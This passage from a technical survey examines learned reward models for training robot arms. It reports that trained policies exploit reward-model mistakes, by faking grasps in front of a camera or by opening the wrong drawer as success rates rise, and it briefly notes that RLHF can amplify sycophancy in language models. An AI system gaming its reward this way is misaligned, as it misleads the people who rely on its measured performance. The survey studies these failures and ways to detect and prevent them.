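| Reporting a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The first three errors affected every model. A model may miss the moment when a button clicks, especially if the click falls between two of the frames it scores. It may fail to distinguish a gripper holding an object from one that only surrounds it. It may also give credit for a gripper being near a drawer handle when the drawer has not moved. In this last case, SOLE-R1 usually gave moderate scores, whereas the general models often reported success. They described a hidden object as lifted, or a nearby object as grasped. The sample is too small to draw conclusions from minor differences between columns, but the gap between 9% and 35% or more is large.

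Schroeder and colleagues also retrained SOLE-R1 without parts of its training:

- Without written reasoning, the rewards became flatter and noisier, and more failures were signal-limited.
- Without recordings of non-expert behaviour, reward hacking increased substantially, even though the data still included reversed videos.
- Without the general exercises about space and time, fewer policies succeeded and reward hacking increased.

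Reward hacking is less common under other conditions. RoboReward, Robometer and the success detectors in human-in-the-loop training all raised the actual success rate of real robot arms. The policies trained with them began with demonstrations or earlier training, which probably kept their practice close to ordinary behaviour. A policy that starts with random movements reaches many strange positions, and some of them may score well. But any policy that practises for long enough can drift towards behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

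### Better judges

SOLE-R1 is good evidence that a better judge reduces reward hacking. Size does not explain its advantage, because it has only eight billion parameters. Written reasoning does not seem to explain it either, since GPT-5 and Gemini also explained their scores, and removing the reasoning from SOLE-R1 mostly weakened its signal. The instructions for Gemini called for a conservative estimate when in doubt, but policies trained on its scores still exploited them.

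SOLE-R1 was also faster, taking about one second per frame on one processor, while GPT-5 took nine and Gemini 3 Pro eight through their public services. Because of this delay, the two general models scored only ten of the 20 frames in each attempt on the real arm, which made them more likely to miss a brief event. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1 in unfamiliar situations, and that robots need separate monitoring and safety limits.

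### More cameras

A camera to one side would have exposed the gap between the simulated hand and the object. The clearest evidence that extra views help comes from a test by Tan and colleagues, in which Robo-Dopamine judged attempts more accurately with several cameras than with one. They say another angle can show whether a task is complete when something blocks the first view. They also attribute the poor results of GVL and another one-camera model, both below 40%, to blocked views. That can't be the whole explanation, because Robo-Dopamine did more than twice as well as either model when it also had only one camera.

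The test used fixed recordings, so it does not show whether extra cameras stop a policy from exploiting the reward during practice. Extra cameras can also make a judge worse. When Schroeder and colleagues added the wrist camera's images to the input for GPT-5 and Gemini, fewer policies succeeded, and the models sometimes reported that there were several robots in the scene. A wrist camera also moves with the arm, so the policy partly controls which images the judge receives and can learn to point the camera wherever failure is hard to see.

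Extra camera views help only with failures that another angle would reveal. They do little about wrong-object failures, which Luo and colleagues study in *CriticHack*. If a robot opens the wrong drawer, for example, that drawer looks open from every angle.

### Touch and force

Some differences between success and failure are invisible from any camera angle. *TaRL* (2026), which learns a reward from demonstrations recorded with touch sensors, points out that visual rewards largely miss how firmly a robot holds an object and how hard it presses. Most earlier work gave touch readings to the policy but did not use them to compute the reward.

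*Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) describes a simulated arm that had to push an object to a target. Without force or touch readings, some policies shoved the object hard or rolled it there. Both methods put the object in the right place, so a check of its final position would have counted them as successes. Such behaviour became much rarer once the reward included touch.

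*DexSkin* (2025) describes a similar improvement on a real robot picking up blueberries. The original policy, trained by imitation without touch, crushed the berries. A second policy then learned to adjust its movements, with a penalty whenever the touch readings exceeded a threshold, and the grip became gentler. The touch readings show when the grip becomes too tight, whereas a camera might show a crushed berry afterwards.

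*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) provides less direct evidence, because touch was an input to the policy and not part of the reward. On three contact-heavy tasks, policies with touch and no wrist camera succeeded more often than policies with a wrist camera and no touch. The experiment used one training seed, and the difference was statistically significant on two of the three tasks.

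Touch therefore supplies information that cameras lack, and it can make a robot gentler. A policy might learn to exploit a touch-based reward, for instance by pressing against the table to produce the same sensor readings as a firm grip, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Non-expert behaviour and a search for mistakes

The SOLE-R1 ablation is the strongest evidence for training on non-expert behaviour, because it changes the data and then measures how policies perform when trained with the resulting reward. It also suggests that reversed videos are a poor substitute for real mistakes. A reversed video shows an expert's movements backwards, while random deviations lead to positions that no expert would reach, such as a gripper closed beside the handle. But the deviations came from a simulator. Robometer also trained on failures and still produced little success in the same 40-task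 test, so examples of failure may be necessary for this kind of practice but aren't sufficient.

Developers can also look for a reward model's mistakes before the robot does. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first train a model of how the environment responds to actions. They then use it to invent a sequence of events $\tau$ that maximises

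$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J(\tau)$ is the total predicted reward and $p(\tau)$ measures how realistic the sequence is. A person labels the result, and any failure among these high-scoring sequences becomes a training example. With $\lambda$ too low, the sequences may make no sense to the person. With $\lambda$ too high, they are ordinary and reveal little. The method also invents sequences with low predicted reward, with high uncertainty and with unusual events.

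In a simple navigation task, the resulting reward model detected every unsafe state, and the program that used it never entered one. Programs trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. The experiments involved no robot, and the people were simulated and always gave correct labels. For a robot arm, the environment model would have to generate convincing images of contact between objects. The person labelling those images would also need to see enough to tell the hovering hand from a grasp, or they would label it a success here too.

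## The dispute over whether test accuracy shows a reward model is safe to train on

Developers want to find a reward model's faults before they use it to train a robot. They usually have the model score held-out recordings with known outcomes and measure its errors. Researchers disagree about what a good result shows. Lee and colleagues regard it as an effective guide to how well a policy will learn. In *CriticHack*, an October 2026 preprint, Luo and colleagues (a different team from the one that trained robots with human corrections) found that a reward model can look accurate, and the robot's success rate can rise, while the robot acts on the wrong object more and more often.

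### The evidence that accuracy predicts performance

Lee and colleagues reused the three simulated tasks, Lift, Can and Square, from their comparison of reward types. They saved copies of their five-point reward model at several stages of fine-tuning, so the copies varied in accuracy. They measured the mean absolute error of each copy, and of the model before fine-tuning, on held-out recordings. Then they trained policies on each model's scores until learning levelled off.

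More accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of $r = 0.83$, so a linear fit accounts for about 69% of the variation in performance. RoboReward 8B's lead over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on a real arm fits this pattern, but two models would fall in the expected order half the time by chance.

Liang and colleagues report a similar result for Robometer. They trained policies on two new tasks with each of the three versions from their small simulation experiment, using five runs per version. Policies learned fastest with the version that ranked attempts best, and needed only a quarter to a half as much practice as with a plain success mark. The team had picked tasks that a robot eventually masters with success marks alone, so the experiment compared speed of learning, not final success.

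Each experiment compares versions of a single model. A half-trained copy is probably worse at most things, including noticing missed grips and telling drawers apart, so its average error tracks all of its faults. Two finished models may have the same average error but quite different faults. Both teams also measured how often the policies succeeded, but not what the policies did when they failed.

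### Why a small average error can do great harm

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) shows theoretically that low prediction error in a reward model does not guarantee low *regret*. Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible policy under the true reward.

An invented example shows how a reward model with low test error can still favor a bad policy. Suppose a test set has 1,000 attempts, and in ten of them the robot opens the wrong drawer. The reward model gives those ten a 1 when they deserve a 0, and scores the other 990 perfectly, so its average error is 0.01. A policy that always opens the wrong drawer would get a reward of 1 from the model, but its true reward would be 0. If the best policy earns a true reward of 1, the regret is also 1, the largest possible.

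The test average weights each kind of attempt by how common it is in the test set, and training changes how common it is. Let $D(\tau)$ be the probability of attempt $\tau$ in the test set, $\pi(\tau)$ its probability under the trained policy, $\hat r$ the predicted reward and $r$ the true one. If the test set covers everything the policy does, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \max_\tau \frac{\pi(\tau)}{D(\tau)} \;\cdot\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\,|\hat r - r|.$$

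In the example, training makes wrong-drawer attempts 100 times as common, so the average error grows from 0.01 to 1. Under the same formula, the error can't grow much if the policy is kept close to the behaviour in the test set. *CriticHack* tests what happens when a policy changes only moderately.

### Success and wrong-object failures that rise together

Luo and colleagues simulated a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot did not open the middle drawer far enough and pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm. The simulator measured the drawers directly, so these counts did not depend on any reward model.

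The initial policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. In the remaining 68.7%, it usually made little progress with anything. Each training run gave this policy 5,040 practice attempts, and the team then tested it from 512 fixed starting conditions.

They compared three learned rewards with a true one. Robometer's reward was its estimated probability of success at the end of the attempt, and RoboReward 8B's was its progress score, rescaled from 0 to 1. The third reward followed the recipe Robometer's developers published for practice on real robots, which combines progress scores with a penalty for each step and stops counting once Robometer detects success. The true reward was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, as a fraction of 54 mm. The table gives changes from the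 initial policy in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True reward | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. Wrong-object failures were 9.2 points higher with Robometer than with the true reward (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result, and the gap across all eight runs per reward was 8.3 points. The small increase under the true reward could be due to chance.

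A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17% to 27%, but missed that wrong-object attempts' share of failures rose from about 17% before training to 34% afterwards.

The team repeated the experiment with another drawer layout and an initial policy that had already practised with learned rewards. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training with a true reward raised success by 13.3 points and left wrong-object failures roughly level. Each policy faced the same starting conditions before and after training, so the team could compare individual attempts. Training had mostly taught an ineffective robot to open drawers, without teaching it which one to open. Across five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures,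 and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

The effect was the same at thresholds from 5 to 40 mm as at 20 mm. By the team's measure, policies trained on the true reward moved about as far from the initial policy as those trained on Robometer's reward, so the effect did not arise simply because Robometer changed the policy more.

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. They tested the initial policy in 120 trials. For each reward, they also ran 120 trials, split equally among three policies trained with it. They did not train any policy further on the robot.

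| Policy on the real arm | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a wide interval, from 4.2 to 25.0, but it excludes zero. The rise in success under Robometer is less certain because its interval includes zero. On the real robot, the evidence that Robometer training did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped.

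### How a good overall score conceals the fault

Robometer looked accurate on the initial policy's attempts, with an AUROC of 0.850. AUROC, a standard measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

This figure mixes two comparisons. Let $A_{S,W}$ be the AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures and $A_{S,N}$ that of successes against the other failures. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures, the overall figure is

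$$A = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N}.$$

The 512 attempts included 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so $\lambda = 72/424$, or 0.17. With Robometer's two values,

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850.$$

Robometer could easily distinguish an open drawer from an idle arm, but it was barely better than chance at distinguishing a success from a wrong-object failure. Even if it had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. In the experiment with the second initial policy, it tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes. Over 20,992 attempts, its AUROC was 0.372 for successes against wrong-object failures and 0.813 overall. Of the 16 attempts it scored highest, 13 were wrong-object failures.

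To find out why, Luo and colleagues kept 3,584 recordings fixed and changed the instruction. The table gives Robometer's average estimated probability of success.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's scores fall sharply when the instruction names a different action, so the model does use the words. But which drawer the instruction names has little effect on the scores. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle one scored higher than attempts that opened the top one. RoboReward 8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, by a smaller margin.

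These results help explain why an earlier test was reassuring. Liang and colleagues had paired videos of successful attempts with instructions from other tasks. Robometer, which had trained on such mismatches, separated matching pairs from mismatched ones better than its rivals. But tasks chosen at random usually involve different actions or types of object, such as a drawer and a cup, so a model can spot most mismatches without learning to tell one drawer from another.

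### Why training makes both outcomes more common

A reward model that scores successes slightly above wrong-object failures favours successes, but both kinds of attempt also compete with many others that score far lower.

The mathematics is simplest for *KL-regularised optimisation*, in which the policy earns reward but pays for departing from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The payment is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

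$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)},$$

where $r(\tau)$ now stands for the score that the reward model gives to an attempt. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total, so the quantity

$$r(\tau) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

must be the same for every attempt. Rearranging gives

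$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Training therefore reweights what the initial policy already did. If $1/\beta = 2$ and one attempt scores 0.5 more than another, training multiplies its frequency relative to the other by $e^{1} \approx 2.7$. A larger $1/\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

The share $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, then starts to change at the rate

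$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)}\bigg|_{1/\beta = 0} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r].$$

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the average of all the initial policy's attempts, even if successful attempts score higher.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for language models trained on human preferences and use it to explain why such training can make a model agree more often with a user's false belief. They also find that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the initial share of responses that show the behaviour, so a fault that the policy almost never shows grows little at first.

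The drawer results can be approximated by hand. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. For the overall mean to come out right, the other failures must have averaged

$$\frac{0.32 - 0.172 \times 0.64 - 0.141 \times 0.61}{0.687} \approx 0.18.$$

Suppose that every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score, and take $1/\beta = 2$. Multiplying each initial share by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the following shares:

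| Outcome | Initial share | Mean score | Weight $e^{2r}$ | Calculated share | Measured share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% | 27.4% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% | 47.6% |

This is a simplification, because scores vary within each outcome and real training can produce movements that the initial policy never made. The close match is also partly due to the choice of $1/\beta$. When Luo and colleagues used the individual scores and set $\beta$ to match the reward gained in training, they predicted a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, the measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2, so the theory correctly predicted that both would increase but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures.

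In the simplified calculation, stronger optimisation would first raise wrong-object failures to about 37% of attempts, then eventually help, because successes score slightly higher. The outcome is worse if wrong-object failures get the highest scores. In a restricted version of the experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of the random numbers from which it generates movements. In one such run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would notice such a large drop in successes, but milder cases are harder to spot because successes rise along with wrong-object failures.

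### Predicting the fault on a second task

Most of these explanations came after the first drawer results, so Luo and colleagues tested the theory by making predictions before training. In the new task, a simulated robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, lay nearby.

The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so it usually stacked the other cube if the two traded places. The alternative to a wrong stack was therefore a correct stack rather than an idle attempt, and the relevant comparison was between their scores. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. With the near-red decoy in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the team predicted that wrong stacks would increase. With the cubes swapped, correct stacks averaged 0.73,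 and the team predicted no increase in wrong stacks.

In a third arrangement, the target was back in the first position, but the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave low scores to blue stacks. Because the policy chose the same position for both colours, the combined scores were higher for the target's position.

| Arrangement | Predicted increase in wrong stacks | Before training | After training with Robometer |
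|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | No | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | No | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on the true reward removed wrong stacks, so the task did not cause the increase. In the other two arrangements, Robometer raised the success rate to 88% and 84%.

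Robometer was a good reward in one of the first two arrangements and a harmful one in the other, although both used the same instruction and cubes. A developer could not have predicted this difference from a single accuracy figure for Robometer, because the result depended on where the cubes lay and how the policy chose between them.

### A check before training

The theory suggests a check that a developer can run before training begins. The developer runs the initial policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the other attempts, training will probably make those failures more common.

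In the experiments, this took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, but with a real robot, a person has to watch the videos, which would take about an hour and a half for 512 attempts at ten seconds each. This is still manual labelling, but it happens once per policy and task instead of throughout practice.

The check was right in all nine experiments to which Luo and colleagues applied it, giving five warnings and four all-clears. They made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is a good record, but the experiments are not independent because they share two tasks and three initial policies. The check also gave a warning when the team scored videos of the initial policy on the real arm. Wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all the videos.

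One difficulty is deciding which attempts compete with each other. In the swapped stacking arrangement, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. A developer who compared wrong stacks with the overall mean, as in the drawer task, would have expected them to become more common, but they disappeared. Luo and colleagues knew to compare them with correct stacks because they had studied how the policy chose its cube.

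The check also covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the initial policy already produces. It would have missed the simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera if no early attempt had done the same.

### Putting the other objects back

Training more gently does not solve the problem, because it also slows the gain in success. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the ranking worse, because successful attempts scored even higher under the wrong instruction.

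The repair that worked changes the images given to the reward model. After each simulated attempt, the program redraws the eight moments that Robometer scores, with every object that the instruction does not name back in its starting position. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction did not name it, the new images show the arm moving in front of a closed drawer. Robometer then scores these images against the original instruction, so nobody has to label anything.

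On the initial policy's attempts, the repair lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the average for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. Training confirmed this, as they rose by only 1.9 points while success rose by 14.1, almost exactly as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done harm, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

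Wrong-object failures still increased when the program redrew the images without moving anything back, so it was the reset that prevented the increase. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. The initial policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those successes it also nudged another drawer. Training with the rule cut the number of successes to 25.

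The repair requires a simulator that can restore and redraw every object, which a robot practising in a real kitchen doesn't have. A simulator that tracks every drawer can also measure directly whether the middle one is open. The best reason to use a learned reward there anyway is that a developer only has to list the objects an instruction names, instead of writing a success test for each task. But the repaired reward can't penalise damage to anything else in the scene, because the images are the same whether or not the robot knocks over a vase while opening the right drawer.

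If labels are available, a small classifier may be enough. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 simulated drawer attempts with known outcomes. Using it to train the second initial policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score didn't improve results further.

### How far the two findings agree

The two findings are largely compatible because they concern different outcomes. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy predicts how much a policy will improve. *CriticHack* is consistent with this, since Robometer separated most failures from successes and raised success almost three quarters as much as the true reward did. Luo and colleagues show that accuracy is a poor guide to which failures will become more common during training. In their drawer task, Robometer raised success more than RoboReward did, though the difference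 is uncertain, and both increased wrong-object failures by about 11 points.

They disagree about how far a developer can rely on a benchmark. Lee and colleagues call benchmark progress a meaningful proxy for real-world usefulness, but that claim is too broad if usefulness includes not opening the wrong drawer. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's attempts involve the wrong object, and a model gives each of them a 5 instead of a 1. This adds only 0.08 to its mean absolute error, in a ranking where the models' errors range from 0.665 to 1.607. A separate score for wrong-object attempts would reveal the problem. Luo and colleagues also recommend training reward models on recordings in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

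*CriticHack* covers only two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and its robot trials cover only the drawer. Each policy had learned a single task, so the results may differ for the general-purpose policies that many laboratories now train. The mistake involving the partly open upper drawer may also have been unusually easy to make.

The initial policies were weak too, which affects the size of the effect. If a policy already succeeded in 90% of attempts, with the rest split evenly between the two kinds of failure, the overall average would be about 0.62, based on Robometer's mean scores from the drawer task. Wrong-object failures, at 0.61, would be slightly below average, so weak optimisation would make them rarer.

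## The dispute over whether the approach scales and saves human work

A reward model that is safe to train on may still be of little use if it works for only a few tasks or takes more work to prepare than it saves. Supporters of perception-based signals say that these signals scale, which can mean that reward models improve with more data, that robots improve with more unsupervised practice, or that people do less work. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a robot could improve every day for a month but still need someone to put the objects back after each attempt.

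### More data for reward models

Recorded failures made Robometer better at ranking attempts, and the larger version of RoboReward made smaller errors than the smaller one. Schroeder and colleagues tested whether a greater variety of tasks also helps. They sorted the robot videos used to train SOLE-R1 into seven types of task:

- lifting an object
- moving an object to a counter from somewhere else, such as a cabinet or a sink
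- moving an object from a counter to such a place
- opening and closing drawers
- opening and closing doors
- pressing buttons
- turning or pulling levers and knobs

Schroeder and colleagues then trained a series of models, each on more of these types of task than the last. Every model had the same starting point, number of training steps and general exercises about space and time. The researchers tested each model in the same way as the full SOLE-R1 and counted the unseen tasks on which the policies passed success thresholds such as 10%, 30% and 50%. Models trained on more types of task led to more solved tasks, which the researchers describe as a scaling law.

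That is a strong term for this experiment. Researchers usually reserve it for a relationship that holds while data or computing grows many thousandfold. Seven task types give at most seven points on a curve, which can't show whether a seventieth type would help as much as the seventh.

The gain may also come partly from training on tasks similar to those in the test. The test tasks include opening and closing a drawer, so a model that trains on drawers for the first time should do better on them even if it learns nothing general. There is some evidence of wider transfer, because policies trained with the full model also learned to slide a puck into a net and to open windows, which are not among the seven types. The result was less impressive in a harder test, where Schroeder and colleagues used SOLE-R1 to steer a policy already trained on many tasks towards one goal in a cluttered simulated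 scene with an ambiguous instruction. Success rose from 2% to a median of 12%, while steering with a plain success mark failed entirely.

Data from outside robotics may matter more than extra robot recordings. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) built reward models for a simulated arm that pushes coloured blocks around a board. They started from either PaLI, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on images and text together, a version whose vision and language parts had been trained only separately, or a network with random initial values. The robot then practised with rewards from each. Policies did better with a PaLI reward model trained on 20% of the robot recordings than with the separately trained version trained on 80%. The randomly initialised network brought hardly any improvement when trained on 10% or 20% of the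 recordings.

### Practice with the model's own estimate of time remaining

The same project, which the team carried out at Google DeepMind, is one of the clearest tests of unsupervised practice on real robots. Its reward comes from the order of frames, but the label is a number of steps instead of a fraction. A model first trains on demonstrations to do two things: copy the person's movements and predict how many steps remain until the goal. Let $d(o, g)$ be the average number of steps that it predicts from image $o$ to goal $g$. The reward for a movement is the reduction in that number,

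$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g),$$

and the attempt counts as a success once

$$d(o_t, g) \le s,$$

where $s$ is a very small number of steps. If a push lowers the prediction from 30 steps to 27, the robot earns 3. If the next push knocks the block away and the prediction rises to 45, the robot loses 18. A robot that stays where it is earns nothing.

During practice, a frozen copy of the model supplies the rewards and determines when each attempt ends, while a second copy controls the robot. Training makes each movement more or less likely depending on the rewards that follow it, with a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, so a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Ghasemipour and colleagues found the threshold on $d$ much more reliable than a separate output trained to detect whether the task was done.

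They also explain why this reward should keep the robot out of trouble. If $V = -d$ is the value function of the people who gave the demonstrations, the reward can be written as

$$r_t = (1-\gamma)\,V(o_{t+1}) + \big[\gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)\big].$$

The part in square brackets has the same form as the progress term in Robo-Dopamine, which speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The remaining part is higher in situations from which the demonstrators usually finished quickly. This encourages the robot to stay in situations like those in the demonstrations, where the predictions are also most likely to be right. But it does not guarantee it, and a policy could still exploit the frozen copy's mistakes.

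The table shows the block-pushing robot's results. Each instruction is to move one block to another, such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". The amounts of practice are percentages of the block-to-block episodes in the full collection of demonstrations.

| Setting | Demonstrations used | Practice | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, simulated | 10% | 1% | 45% | 75% |
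| Blocks, real | 20% or 80% | About 3%; 20 hours on three or four stations | 62–63% | 87–88% |
| Simulated blocks, after demonstrations with real ones | 80% | 3% | 22% | 59% |
| Banana, real | 80%, plus practice with blocks | About 8 hours on two stations | 63% | 85% |

On the real robots, four times as many demonstrations barely changed the imitation policy's success rate, while 20 hours of practice raised it by about 25 points. In simulation, eight times as many demonstrations raised success only from 45% to 60%, half the gain from a small amount of practice. This is good evidence that practice can produce improvements that more demonstrations do not.

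The last row is the most interesting for scaling. Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the blocks with an artificial banana and asked the robot to push it to various parts of the board. Neither the policy nor the reward model had trained on this task. A banana tends to spin when pushed off-centre, and the policy learned to push it at the middle or the tips. But the robot, the board and the kind of movement were the same as before, so the result doesn't show that the reward would work for a task like opening a drawer.

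One operator looked after all the stations. The operator put back fallen blocks, reshuffled any station that nobody had shuffled for three to five minutes, and could end an attempt if a station got into a bad state, but gave no labels and did not correct the robot's movements. With three or four stations, one person thus oversaw 60 to 80 hours of robot practice in 20 hours, whereas collecting demonstrations takes one person per robot.

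Pushing blocks is well suited to this arrangement because the robot can start on a new instruction wherever the blocks end up, much as the grasping robots could start again after dropping an object. By contrast, a folded shirt has to be unfolded, or a filled box emptied, before the robot can repeat the task.

The cameras were also good enough for this task, but they aren't always. In a simulated test with two arms, one hand held a socket and the other had to insert a peg. When the socket began to slip, which was barely visible from one camera and invisible from the others, the model's predictions immediately spread out over a range of recovery times. But no camera could show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so Ghasemipour and colleagues had the robot practise with a true success signal, a bonus from the simulator when the peg got there.

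### Practice with human labels

Robots have also improved through practice on much harder jobs, but a person judged every attempt. Amin and colleagues trained $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The value function described earlier uses the person's success marks to estimate how each stretch of movement changed the expected outcome.

The policy learns from these estimates in an unusual way. For a stretch of $N$ steps, the program calculates the *advantage*,

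$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

which is how much better things went than expected. The program then attaches the words "Advantage: positive" to the training example if the result is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" if it isn't. The policy learns to imitate both kinds of movement, along with the words that go with them. In use, it receives the positive words and produces the better kind. Bad attempts remain useful in this way, because the policy learns what distinguishes them from good ones.

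Amin and colleagues always count human corrections as positive, which they acknowledge assumes that experts always correct well. They also acknowledge that even experts can't keep the quality of their interventions consistent or improve subtle things such as speed. The team uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it might not find by itself.

Four robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, without any corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded successfully per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. Boxes needed more data and some corrections, with each round consisting of 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Output per hour fell after the first round but reached twice its original level after the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes with about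 90% success within ten minutes.

As a rough estimate, a round of practice would have taken about 17 robot-hours for the clothes and 160 for the boxes if every attempt had lasted as long as the time limit in that task's tests.

Practice can also remove a specific mistake. In another test, a shirt lay on the table in a position that often led the starting policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time under a strict standard.

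These results support the claim that robots improve with practice, but not that they do so unsupervised. Amin and colleagues state that their system is not fully autonomous and relies on people for labels, interventions and resets. A reward model could replace people in labeling, but the results might be worse. In RoboReward's tests on a real robot arm, policies trained with human labels did better on both tasks.

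Physical Intelligence reports that $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. It also reports that $\pi_{0.6}$, the model on which $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ builds, packed customer orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. These runs show that a trained policy can work for hours with little help, but not that it can be trained with little help.

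### Coding agents that write the checks and resets

People usually have to build the success check and arrange the resets before a robot can practise alone. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave much of this work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. The team, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, built eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own agent.

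For each task, a person records a few minutes of successes and failures, labels them, and states how accurate and fast the check must be. The agent then writes a check, tests it on the labelled recordings, studies its mistakes and revises it. It can't train a model on those recordings or change how the score is calculated. But revising a check based on its mistakes still tends to fit it to the recordings, so it may be less accurate on new attempts.

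One task was to thread a zip tie by passing its strap through the small head. The agent used SAM3, a model that outlines objects named in a text prompt. The agent tried different prompts, cropped the images and adjusted a depth threshold to remove the background. From a single camera, a strap that only lies across the head may appear to pass through it, just as the simulated hand in front of the camera appeared to be grasping. The agent's final check therefore used two cameras, one above the table and one on the right, and tested whether the outlines fitted together in both views. The agent also rewrote the program to return a result in under 150 milliseconds.

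The check for inserting a pin into a hole used how well the pin lined up with the hole, how deep it sat, as calculated from the arm's position, and the force on the hand. Images alone might not show that a pin is slightly too high, but the joint angles would.

The agents also wrote the programs that reset the scene. These programs often put the robot at the start of the hardest part of the task, such as holding a pin just above the hole, so that it spent its time practicing that part. Limits on movement and grip force made failed attempts end in a harmless stall, so no one had to stand by to protect the equipment.

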